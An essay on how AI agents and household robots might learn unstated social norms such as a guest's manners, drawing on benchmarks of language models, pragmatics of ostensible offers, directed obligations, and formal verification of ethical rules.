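A tactful guest by the fridge learns not to fetch the milk when the host's daughter shakes her head, even though she states no rule. People learn much of what they know about manners this way. They notice what others do, such as leaving their shoes in a row inside the door, and how others react when someone does something different. If an agent could use such evidence, designers wouldn't have to enter practice(ankara, shoes_off) by hand.

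### Norms as patterns of disapproval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define a sanction as any utterance or act that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a mild reminder to exclusion. They call behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and if that pattern holds even among strangers.

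They use "conventional" more loosely than Lewis did. Following Ruth Millikan, they count a pattern as a convention if people reproduce it because of the weight of precedent. Their test is to imagine editing someone's memories. If a person remembered everyone saying "duck duck duck" instead of "hello", that person would start greeting people with "duck duck duck", and the more memories we changed, the more likely this would be. Someone who takes their shoes off only to protect the carpet would keep doing so no matter what they remembered others doing, so they are not following a convention.

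Here the disapproval has to be conventional, but the behaviour doesn't. This suits the norm against looking in a host's bathroom cabinet, since an agent that tracked people's reactions wouldn't be misled by how many guests look in private. Such reactions are rare because hosts seldom catch anyone, but Leibo and colleagues point out that a sanction need not reach its target. If the host complains to friends the next day, the friends learn about the norm even if the guest never hears of the complaint.

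The theory assumes that a newcomer can recognise a sanction, but a newcomer may not. Leibo and colleagues recount how the anthropologist Briggs, while living with an Inuit group in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public. Her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger sanctions before she understood. A robot in the hall could just as easily fail to recognise a host's glance at its wheels as a sanction.

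Leibo and colleagues reserve the word "norm" for patterns that hold among strangers. One of them grew up in a family whose members had to wash their hands when they came home, and they class this as a convention with a narrow scope. A household's rule about shoes would be another. But strangers expect guests in general to follow the custom of the house, so an agent might know that norm before it arrives and only need to find out what the household's custom is.

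The theory does not distinguish good norms from bad ones. It classifies a household's disapproval of women who eat before the men have finished in the same way as its disapproval of muddy boots, and Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can stabilise bad behaviour. An agent that watches for sanctions could learn that a practice exists, but not that it is permissible.

### Norms that people can't put into words

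Leibo and colleagues call a norm explicit if the people who enforce it can state it in shared wording, as they can with laws and proverbs. An implicit norm has no such wording, although people mostly agree about particular cases. Their main example is how close to stand to someone in conversation. Asked for the right distance, people might give different figures, such as a third of a metre, or show it with their hands. The distance also varies by culture. In one study, Japanese participants sat further apart than Venezuelans while talking, with Americans in between. Tipping is similar. In many countries everyone knows that leaving nothing is wrong, but the right amount depends on the restaurant, the service and the place, and few people could say exactly how.

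Unstated norms can conflict with stated ones. On a road with a posted limit of 65 miles an hour, drivers may expect each other to do 75 and honk at a driver who obeys the sign.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, explain the difference between explicit and implicit norms by how the brain stores them. They model a person as having something like a large language model in their head, and as deciding what to do by using it to complete a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" An explicit norm is a sentence that the person recalls and adds to the situation. An implicit norm is stored in the strengths of the network's connections, so there is no sentence to recall. Practice can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. A child who has to remember "shoes off"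 becomes an adult who takes them off without thinking, and who may struggle to say how the rule applies to clean sandals.

This is a hypothesis about the brain, and the main argument for it is that it explains familiar facts about norms without assuming that people maximise a reward. If it is right, designers who ask people to write down their manners will get an incomplete list. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that a rule short enough to spread by word of mouth contains too little information to cover unusual cases, a problem they call the "poverty of proverbs". "Guests keep out of the fridge" is a rule of this sort.

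A formal agent could still get an implicit norm right. A designer could measure how far apart people stand and put the results in a table, with a range for each culture, relationship and noise level. Nobody in the community would recognise the table as their rule, so the norm would still be implicit by Leibo and colleagues' definition. But the agent could use the table to stand in the right place and would judge correctly in the cases it covers, even though nobody had stated the norm in the terms by which people enforce it.

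### Rules that seem to do nothing

An agent cannot work out every unstated norm by asking what would harm or help people, because some norms are not meant to prevent harm or help anyone. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call these "silly rules", in contrast to "important rules", which directly affect people's welfare, such as rules about sharing resources or not hurting anyone.

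Silly rules can still be useful to a group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show formally that if such rules impose no burden, groups with more of them achieve higher payoffs, and in their simulations silly rules made groups more robust and adaptable. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) summarises the finding as groups with enough silly rules of little burden being better able to maintain their size when something shook members' confidence that the group could enforce its important rules.

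The explanation is that silly rules give people more chances to see whether others enforce rules at all. Suppose the rule against stealing has a 5% chance of being tested at any dinner, through a breach or an opportunity for one, and four silly rules each have an independent 50% chance. Someone there then has a 94% chance of seeing how people react when at least one of the five rules is tested, compared with 5% for the rule against stealing alone. This is useful only if people who enforce one kind of rule tend to enforce the other. Following the silly rules must also do little harm. The norm about the last apple is probably the nearest thing to a silly rule among the four norms for guests, and it wastes food if the apple ends up in the bin.

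*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* extends the idea to artificial agents that learn by trial and error, and reports that silly rules help them learn to follow and enforce rules. An agent that ignored every rule whose point it couldn't see might therefore weaken other rules too, and it would sometimes be wrong about which rules have no point.

### Inferring the rule from what people do

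*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) combines explicit rules with learning. Each norm is a logical rule, but the agent has to infer which rules are in force. An obligation in this system has a condition, a result and a deadline. For example, if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% polluted, you must clean it within 20 steps. The condition can include a role, such as cleaner here or guest in the rule that guests ought to follow a household's practices.

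The agent assumes that the others share a set of norms and mostly keep to them while pursuing their own interests. If someone passes up a thing they would normally want, this is evidence of a norm. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the act if the norm exists ÷ probability of the act if it doesn't)

Suppose an agent watches a bowl with one apple in it and initially assigns a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) to a norm against taking the last apple. It estimates that a hungry diner would leave the apple 90% of the time if the norm existed and 20% of the time if it didn't. Each hungry diner who leaves the apple therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The probability rises to 33% after one diner, 69% after two, and 91% after three. But if the diners have just eaten a large pudding, they would leave the apple 90% of the time whether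 or not the norm existed. The ratio is then 1, and the agent learns nothing about the norm however many of them it watches. The agent therefore needs to know what people want before it can infer a norm from their behavior.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a simulated world where agents gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. A learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and had to identify those norms from 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error can take millions of steps.

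The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map and often failed to deliver. After 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 40%, because the failures counted as evidence against the duty.

More often, the learner accepted norms that didn't exist. By the end it had found 83% of the five real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. In some runs it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaner kept the river from ever getting that dirty, so nobody had ever moved under those conditions. A guest who never sees anyone open the cupboard under the stairs might likewise conclude that it is off limits, when it only holds a broken vacuum cleaner. For a guest, this error is usually less embarrassing than missing a real norm, but an agent with two false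 norms for every true one would behave oddly.

Role-specific norms were also harder to pass on. In another experiment, new agents replaced old ones that died. With a lifespan of 50 steps, agents passed on a prohibition against eating too many apples, which all six followed. They did not reliably pass on the role-specific obligations even with a lifespan of 600 steps, partly because a new agent had only one other agent in its role to learn from. A lone dinner guest has no other guest to learn from, and copying the hosts can mislead, since they may wear outdoor shoes inside or keep opening the fridge but would not tolerate this from a visitor.

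The method can't find a norm that is missing from its list of 68. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could propose plausible norms, express them in ordinary language and judge whether behaviour complies with them. This would greatly lengthen the list, but the agent would still have to identify the right norm from what it sees.

### Fifty arbitrary norms in a café

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test how well language models work out an unstated norm in *NormGym*. A newcomer joins six to ten agents in a simulated café and has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The others follow a norm that nobody mentions. Any agent can physically break it, but a red X visible to everyone then marks the offender for one step.

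The 50 norms are deliberately silly so that a model can't recall them from its training. After 200 steps of interaction, the newcomer uses its final guess about the norm in new test episodes, where the shortest route to its goal always breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success if the newcomer completes the whole task without breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3% of the test episodes in the café and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. The tasks themselves were easy, and Opus 5 scored 95.7% for reaching its goals, whether or not it followed the norm. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%.

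| Kind of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, knowing the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | People in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% |
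| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's two overall scores differ by nearly 47 points, which is good evidence that its main difficulty was finding the norm rather than obeying it. The allocation norms are the closest to norms of role, since seven of the eleven depend on which group an agent belongs to. Opus 5 did worst on these, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, so the results don't clearly show that group-based norms are harder for models in general.

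What the models learned carried over to nine other layouts, such as a bank and a library, where Opus 5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 40.7%.

Li and colleagues report a human success rate of 88.0%, based on the best performance on each norm rather than the average. They recruited 50 people, each of whom tried two norms from a random selection of 25. With about four attempts per norm, the best will usually be well above the average. The figure shows that people can solve most of these problems, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

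The models learned mainly from their own mistakes. Their guesses improved most after they received a penalty (a red X) themselves, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but kept the belief until it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

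The stronger models improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. Training a small model on some norms raised its success on other norms of the same kind from zero to at most 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

Even a newcomer that succeeded could infer rules that were not part of the norm. Opus 5 often ended with four or more rules, and 43% of its rules were spurious. In one example, it correctly worked out that the queue bends to the left, but added an exit route and several areas to keep clear. Such additions make little difference if they never restrict what the agent needs to do, but a household agent that wrongly believed it must not cross the kitchen doorway would be less useful for clearing the table.

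These agents are language models, not formal ethical agents. A conventional planning program given the true norm as a formula succeeded in every episode, outperforming GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same information. Without the norm, the planner failed every time. A language model could guess the norm and a planner could carry it out, but if the guess were wrong, the planner would still follow it exactly.

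The norm is easier to discover in this design than at a dinner, because there is only one, it never changes, and a visible mark immediately follows every breach. A host is more likely to say nothing and not invite the guest again. But a real guest can usually draw on what they know about other homes, which Li and colleagues deliberately rule out. Newer models may also do better.

A deeper limit is that *NormGym* only tests whether an agent can find a norm that someone has already stated precisely and then hidden. Each of the 50 norms is a formal predicate, because the program needs a formula to decide when to show a red X. For instance, the norm about the left door is the condition that if an agent's next square is a door, it is the left door. *NormGym* can't test whether an agent could learn how much to tip or how close to stand, because nobody has a formula for marking the answers. To test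 those, researchers would probably have to use people's reactions as the standard, and people sometimes disagree.

### Copying more than the norm

A newcomer who watches others still has to separate the norm from everything else they do. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Reading the Room*. In their experiments, a small language model joins two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The other two share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer breaks the norm, the other two reply "No response", which gives no hint of what went wrong.

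Memory of earlier discussions was not enough for the newcomer to learn the norm, even when a much stronger model wrote its replies. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component to work out the norm and edit the newcomer's answers. They tried four versions, including one that imitated the group's style and one that compared answers the group had accepted with answers it had ignored. The component helped considerably, but the results varied greatly with the type of norm and the model.

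The researchers next gave individual members of the group harmless habits, such as writing everything in lower case or using a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real norm best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the component's description of it also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish", which were only other members' habits. The versions that took sanctions into account copied somewhat less.

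Children also copy pointless actions, often because they take them to be norms, but they copy less when copying has a downside for them. To see whether the models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the others long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A sensible newcomer would drop the sonnet, but the newcomers' accuracy and their compliance with the real norm both fell steeply with nearly every version and model. For the model that had done best at finding norms, both fell by more than half.

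Li and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms where it had scored perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six and never mistook the habit for the norm, although in one case it interpreted the pauses as a right-of-way rule.

The two results are compatible. In *NormGym*, a red X shows who did something wrong and when, so a habit that is never marked with one is easier to dismiss. The model had also already mastered the eight norms. In *Reading the Room*, the newcomer has to guess which of several regular features of the conversation got it a reply. A newcomer could test this better by leaving out one habit at a time and seeing whether the other participants still answer. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should similarly check whether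 a response would have drawn a sanction without a particular behaviour.

A dinner guest can rarely experiment. If the host takes off their shoes, drops their keys in a bowl and hums on the way to the kitchen, the guest should copy only the first. An adult can tell this because they already know that households have rules about shoes and not about humming. Such knowledge doesn't help with the arbitrary norms in both experiments, so the results probably understate how well the same models would do in an ordinary household. The results are a better guide to how the models would do in a household whose customs are unlike anything in the training data.

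### When the household states its rules

Models do much better when someone tells them the local rule. Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 passed 87% of the Korean Lunar New Year episodes in LUDIUS, the household-robot benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra passed 85%. The older GPT-4o passed 37%, but it often wrote its reply as text instead of using the command that makes the robot speak.

A high score could mean that a model already knew Korean customs and ignored the instructions. To check this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes so that, for instance, the robot had to serve children before elders. They tested seven frontier models, for a total of 77 combinations of model and episode. The models had passed 57 of these under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those 57 under the reversed rules.

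This resembles the removal test for a formal agent, in which a designer changes the social fact and checks that the duty changes with it. The models passed almost perfectly. Their verdicts evidently depended on what the household had said, not on a fixed idea of what Korean families do. Leibo and colleagues argue that implicit norms usually prevail when they conflict with explicit ones, and they compare this to how retraining a model changes its behaviour more reliably than instructions do. Here a written instruction overrode whatever the models had absorbed about serving elders first, which is some evidence against applying the claim about implicit norms to language models.

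The test is small, though, and it counts only cases the model had already passed once. Kim and colleagues also caution that changing one family's stated rules doesn't show how models would cope with other households or cultures. A reversed rule is still an explicit instruction, so it's less obvious what a model would do if the grandmother only looked hurt when the children ate first.

Taken with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that current models mostly follow a local rule once someone states it, but often miss one that nobody has stated. The two benchmarks use different tasks and mostly different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The cleanest comparison is within *NormGym*, where telling the same model the norm more than doubled its success rate. These results favour robots that ask about norms. A guest can easily ask "Do you take your shoes off here?", and the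 host's answer states the norm. Asking works less well for norms about asking itself, because a guest who asks whether they are close enough to the host to open the fridge has more or less shown that they aren't.

### Knowing how people treat their friends

An agent may have learned that a relationship matters and still leave it out of its decisions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents six language models with cases in which someone witnesses a crime. The offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and the offence ranges from minor to critical. The models answer three questions about each case: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it?

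Closeness made a large difference to the models' predictions of what people would do. They predicted that people would often protect their friends and family, and would report about half of the cases overall. Closeness made much less difference to whether the models said that reporting was right and that they would do it themselves. On average, they said so more than 90% of the time. When the burglar was the witness's best friend, the model o3-mini said that reporting was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but it predicted that loyalty would keep people from reporting him.

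As a check, four people judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions differed from their judgments by about 23 percentage points on average. However, the annotators had to say whether someone *should* report the crime, which is not quite the same as predicting whether people *would*.

The study treats the gap between prediction and decision as a lack of social sensitivity, which is debatable. Even if most people would cover up a serious assault by their brother, an adviser shouldn't necessarily recommend it. An agent that did whatever it expected people to do would copy their failings along with their customs. The bathroom cabinet example raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

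The objection is much weaker for a norm whose content depends on closeness. The norm permits an old friend to open the fridge without asking, so there is no violation to excuse. An agent that predicted this correctly but still made the friend ask would have misunderstood the norm. The study can't show whether models would make this mistake, because it covers only crimes and uses models that newer ones have surpassed.

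Kim and colleagues found that, across the best model from each of six providers, robots passed 87.4% of the episodes that required them to remember a person's preferences, belongings or routines. They did worse at judging whom to approach and what to share, given people's roles, closeness and trust. This was among the three weakest of the 15 skills, with pass rates between 63% and 68%. An agent would need that kind of judgement to find out whether a guest has refrigerator rights. Even if it knew how many times the guest had visited, and that the host had said "help yourself" on the last visit, it would still have to decide whether the host had meant the biscuits on the table or the whole kitchen.

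## What is lost, and what is gained, when a norm becomes a rule

In many homes, a guest offers to wash up after dinner and the host refuses. The guest may not expect to wash anything, but would seem a little rude not to offer. A designer can write this norm as a short rule: after dinner the guest offers to wash up, and if the host refuses, the guest thanks them and drops the subject. An agent with this rule would say the right words at most dinners without representing why guests make the offer.

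### What the offer does

People sometimes make invitations they don't intend anyone to accept. Isaacs and Clark (1990), in *Ostensible Invitations*, collected 156 examples, nearly all from students who reported conversations from memory. In one, Ross calls Cathy, whom he is dating, to cancel an evening of studying because his friends want him in Berkeley a night early. He asks if she wants to come. Neither expects her to say yes, and she says she'll pass. Ross has shown that he still likes her company, and Cathy has shown that she isn't offended, without either saying so.

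Isaacs and Clark find five properties in such invitations, and they count offers as members of the same family. An offer to wash up often has all five:

- the guest speaks as if making a serious offer;
- guest and host both recognise the pretence, and each knows that the other does;
- the host plays along by answering as if the offer were serious;
- if the host asked "do you really want to?", the guest couldn't honestly say either yes or no;
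- the main purpose goes unstated, which is to show that the guest noticed the work and that the host wanted company rather than help.

Unlike a lie, which fails if the hearer sees through it, this exchange depends on the host seeing through the offer. Some guests do mean the offer, and people can usually tell. Isaacs and Clark compared 72 insincere invitations and offers with 72 genuine ones. Something made acceptance implausible from the start in 44% of the insincere cases and 7% of the genuine ones. Insincere inviters also tend to hedge and not to insist. "I could give you a hand, if you like" sounds more sincere from a guest at the sink with rolled-up sleeves than from one still in their chair.

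Buss (1999), in *Appearing Respectful*, explains why an offer that changes nothing can matter. We acknowledge other people's dignity indirectly when we let their interests limit what we do, and directly when we are polite to them. She imagines a community whose members all honour one another's rights but study their fingernails whenever someone speaks to them. They would still be failing to treat each other with respect. Washing the dishes would serve the host's interests, but the offer itself acknowledges the host, even if the host declines it.

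The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun similarly argues that civility communicates basic moral attitudes and is more than conformity to what others expect, according to a review of *Moral Aims* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Love (2017) disputes this account and argues that we show civility when we disagree, by challenging people's ideas in ways that respect their worth. Love's account may suit politics, but Calhoun's fits manners at dinner better, because a guest who offers to wash up isn't disagreeing with anyone.

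Rules about the state of the kitchen do not capture this, because the offer does not change the kitchen. A designer can add a constitutive rule under which offering to wash up counts as thanking the host, and give "the guest has thanked the host" a high score for respect. Robert Nozick proposed something similar for decision theory in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), where the value of an act includes what it symbolises as well as what it causes.

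However, the same words can mean different things. Suppose one guest says "do let me wash up" and means it as thanks. Another says it while looking at yesterday's pans, and the host takes it as a remark about the state of the kitchen. Under the constitutive rule, both count as thanks. Buss gives a subtler case, in which someone treats a shy stranger with all the formality of their own circle to remind the stranger that they don't belong.

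*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether language models can recognize mock politeness, in which a courteous form conveys an attack, sarcasm or pressure. Given the whole scene, Gemma-31B scored 65.7%. Adding a definition of mock politeness to the prompt lowered its score to 61.1% and a smaller model's from 40.7% to 29.2%. Adding a commentary on the scene raised the scores to 85.2% and 60.6%. The models apparently benefited a good deal from help with the particular scene, but not from a general account of mock politeness.

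Under a better constitutive rule, the offer would count as thanks only if guest and host both believe that the guest means it that way, and each knows that the other believes it. Logics of knowledge and belief can express this condition, so the loss is limited to formalisms that can't represent beliefs about other people's beliefs, such as the value filter. Even with a richer logic, the agent still has to work out what the host believes.

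### Whether good behaviour is enough

One could reply that a machine need only behave well. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" of this kind, which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match an ethicist's. The reply is stronger for manners than for morality in general. Miss Manners, whom Buss quotes, writes that manners involve "the appearance of things, rather than the total reality". A guest who offers to wash up while wanting to go home is still polite, and it's hard to see why a robot that wants nothing would be less polite.

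Buss agrees that appearances matter, but she holds that treating people with respect also means acting politely *because* they have dignity. Someone who is charming to a person they plan to murder is a hypocrite, and it would make no sense to call them one if polite words implied nothing about the speaker. If the victim knows about the plan, the courtesies are empty gestures.

Nobody is deceiving a host who knows that a rule produced the robot's offer. The host might take the offer as they would a printed thank-you card from a shop, which may express the shopkeeper's regard for customers. A robot's courtesy can likewise express the regard of the people who built or sent it. It can express the robot's own regard only if the robot has any, and a rule about what to say doesn't show whether it does.

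Good behaviour also requires more than the reply allows for. Buss points out that manners sometimes require people to break the usual rules, because a courtesy is no use if the other person will take it for rudeness. A host with a broken wrist may say "no, no, sit down" out of habit, and a guest who sits down instead of helping has misunderstood. To reach the right verdict in such cases, an agent needs some idea of what its act will convey to that particular host that evening, which means representing at least part of the ground.

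Gohari Sadr and colleagues measured the gap between polite wording and the right response. In one of their scenarios, an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "be my guest this time", and the passenger should insist on paying. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of the replies by the model Llama 3 as polite or somewhat polite, but in scenarios that required taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness, only 41.7% of its replies were appropriate. Typical failures included accepting an offer without first refusing it.

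Language models can improve at this without anyone spelling out what the ritual means. Prompting in Persian instead of English raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6%, and further training also helped Llama 3. These models are old, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still concludes that models reproduce the surface markers of politeness without applying the norms robustly across cultures. However, the study that reported these results is a main part of the survey's evidence.

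### Who may complain

Suppose a guest goes home without offering to wash up. If the host, Marco, cooked and will do the dishes, the guest should apologise to him. If Marco's brother Paolo cooked and now has to wash up alone, the guest should apologise to Paolo. The encoding with roles and practices gives ought(g, h, offer) in both cases. The h identifies the household where the duty holds, but not which member the guest has wronged.

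Legal theorists have a vocabulary for this, which *Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) takes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. If one person has a claim-right, another has an obligation *directed to* that person. A designer can represent this obligation as ought(x, y, h, a), where x owes the act to y. Hohfeld also treated the power to change someone's rights and duties as a separate category. If the guest owes the offer to Paolo, Marco may not be able to release the guest by saying "oh, Paolo doesn't mind", because that power may be Paolo's alone.

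The designer must also decide who may complain about a breach. *Contracts for Interacting Two-Party Systems* (2012) mentions two theories of directed obligation. I owe a duty to the person who benefits from it on the benefit theory, and to the person who can claim its performance on the claimant theory. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) notes that whoever monitors or remedies a breach may be neither the right-holder nor the person with the duty. Paolo's mother might well scold the guest on his behalf, but another guest who also sat and watched him scrub has no standing to do so. The designer therefore needs a separate predicate for standing, such as may_complain(z, x, a), and rules for when people lose it.

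The value filter and undirected rules of obligation lose this information, but logics with directed obligations keep it. Even so, checking that such a logic is consistent may reveal little about relations between people. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) defines a claim-right as an obligation on every individual not to interfere with what the right-holder has a right to. A program then confirmed that the theory's axioms are consistent by finding a model with one context, two possible worlds and a single individual. This model is enough to prove consistency, but it contains no second person whom the first could wrong.

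### When a custom has lapsed

Suppose a designer records that two families expect guests to offer to wash up. One family later buys a dishwasher and now finds the offer puzzling, while the other still expects it. An agent with the old records makes the same offer in both homes. It would pass the removal test, but it has no way to notice that one record is out of date.

Every formalism that takes its facts as given has this problem, and so does a model whose training ended before the dishwasher arrived.

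Deleting the old custom isn't quite enough, because the guest still has something to be grateful for. Stohr (2018), in *The Etiquette of Eating*, argues that dinner-party conventions matter morally because they help people pursue shared moral aims. She wrote in an earlier book that rules of etiquette bind "insofar as they are the established vehicle" for expressing such aims (quoted in *Principles, Virtues, or Detachment*, 2022). So if the offer stops being an established way to say thank you, the guest should find another, such as a message the next day. A designer can allow for this by storing the aim separately from the custom that expresses it. The agent then keeps "guests thank their hosts" and replaces only the fact about how people in this house do it.

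To notice the change, the agent needs a degree of confidence in each recorded custom and a way to revise it. This is difficult when polite hosts hide their displeasure. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the family still expects the offer, odds of 19 to 1. It then sees other guests leave without offering, and the host never looks displeased. If the custom has lapsed, the host has no displeasure to show. If the custom still holds and hosts hide their displeasure half the time, each such evening halves the odds, and after five the agent should think that the custom has probably lapsed. But if hosts hide it 95% of the time, as good hosts do, the agent needs 58 evenings. It would learn faster by asking, or by making the offer and seeing whether the host looks puzzled.

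Sometimes people keep up a custom after its meaning has changed. Men may hold doors for women as often as they did fifty years ago, while more women find it condescending. An agent that only counted how often men hold doors would not detect the change.

### Objecting in the name of good manners

In one house, everyone waits for the grandmother to start eating. In another, the family invites its cleaner to dinner and expects her to eat standing by the door. If someone has marked only the grandmother's custom as permissible, the agent rightly finds no duty to go along with the cleaner's treatment, but it cannot explain what is wrong with that treatment.

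Buss thinks the objection follows from the purpose of manners. If that purpose is to acknowledge everyone's dignity, a code that denies some people's dignity is bad manners as well as bad morals. Her example is a code in India under which Brahmins ritually humiliated Untouchables, who had to call their own children "calves" or something similar. A code can still recognize rank. Students can defer to teachers in ways that teachers don't return, provided that each can still show the other respect. By this standard, the family may keep its custom about the grandmother but not the one about the cleaner.

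A designer could represent the standard by recording what each custom expresses and about whom, and adding a rule that a practice doesn't count as good manners if it expresses that someone lacks worth. This requires a formalism that can mention the purpose of a practice, not only list acts and verdicts. The agent could then object in terms that the family already accepts.

People who agree on the rule may still disagree about what a gesture expresses. Buss describes such a dispute over a code that requires men to hold doors for women. Its critics think the gesture treats women as inferior and so fails as manners. Its defenders think the gesture shows respect, and that the fault lies in a false belief about how women differ from men. Cardiff University's *Two Types of Civility* observes that someone who doubts such a courtesy has to choose between upsetting people and conforming to keep things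 pleasant.

An agent that is confident of its objection also has reason to be careful. Olberding (2015), in *It's Not Them, It's You*, accepts that independent judgement can help people revise harmful practices. But she warns that anyone who decides alone that a shared practice is wrong is setting their view against the accumulated wisdom of generations, and she finds more humility about this in Confucian thought. In *20 Theses Regarding Civility*, Olberding adds that incivility can signal moral alarm, but that people stop noticing the signal if others overuse it. People would soon ignore a robot that objected to every unfamiliar custom. The robot could still bring the cleaner a chair and raise the matter with the family afterwards.

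### What people can do with a written rule

When a norm is written as a rule, a designer can find and correct a faulty line, and other people can dispute it. A family in which only the third refusal counts can object to the line "if the host refuses, drop the subject" before the agent acts on it. It is hard to object to a human guest's habits that early.

A written rule gives a household more say than an unstated norm only if the household can see the rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that whoever writes an agent's specification determines which behaviour it permits and which it blocks. If the manufacturer keeps the rule secret, the household may have even less say than under an unstated norm, since it could at least ask a human guest what they were thinking.

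In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) reject some designers' hope that approval by the people affected can also guarantee that the rules are right. A mistake they encountered while developing a smart home with the program JUNO led them to conclude that a system is not correct by construction just because the residents have signed off every value and priority.

### A fire after dark

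The smart home followed the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending a bad consequence or using one to achieve a good one, even if the good outweighs the bad.

The designers gave "the lights are on" a score of −1, because lighting uses resources, and "people are safe" a score of 10. Suppose a fire breaks out at night. The house can turn on the lights and start an evacuation, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9, so the good outweighs the bad. But the lights make people safe by letting them see their way out, so a consequence with a negative score is a means to a good one. The doctrine forbids this, so the house doesn't evacuate anyone.

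Each entry looks harmless by itself, and most families would agree that lighting has a small cost, that safety matters far more, and that one shouldn't do harm as a means to an end. Dennis and Fisher argue that many people could approve such a model without noticing what follows from it. Their own simplified version shows how easily this happens, because it contains a second breach that they don't mention. It lists "the lights are on" as an intended consequence of turning on the lights, so carrying out the plan also means intending a bad consequence. JUNO's developers couldn't agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of the lights being on, so that the cost is no longer a means to the evacuation.

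Since approval isn't enough, Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property. One is whether the program correctly implements its ethical theory. They tested a robot that ranked its options by Asimov's laws, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and self-protection third. Model checking over every combination of rankings for two or three tasks showed that the robot violated the third law only when all its alternatives violated the first or second. They stress that this didn't check whether the laws themselves matched anyone's values.

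The other kind of property is whether the designers chose the right rules, and they check it with specific scenarios. For an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing, they ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They then varied the available landing sites and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a public road only if it had no empty field to land in. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describe a further check that varied whether the aircraft's plans succeeded, and list getting the information needed to begin ethical reasoning among the open questions.

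A designer could check an artificial dinner guest with both a proof and a test scenario. The proof could establish that the agent always offers to wash up and never repeats the offer after a refusal. The scenario with the broken wrist would then show that this behavior is sometimes wrong, but only if someone had thought to test it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* accordingly recommends treating a certificate as a partial guarantee that depends on how complete the specification is.

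Agents that learn their rules need checking more than once. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent could store what it learns as explicit rules, re-check them against standard scenarios while it runs, and alert someone if its users' preferences seem to conflict with ordinary ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) takes up the broader idea, applying formal checks throughout an AI system's development. A re-check could catch an agent that had learned from its family to ignore the cleaner. It would be less useful for detecting that the custom about washing up had lapsed, unless someone kept the standard scenarios up to date.

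### A delivery robot and a companion

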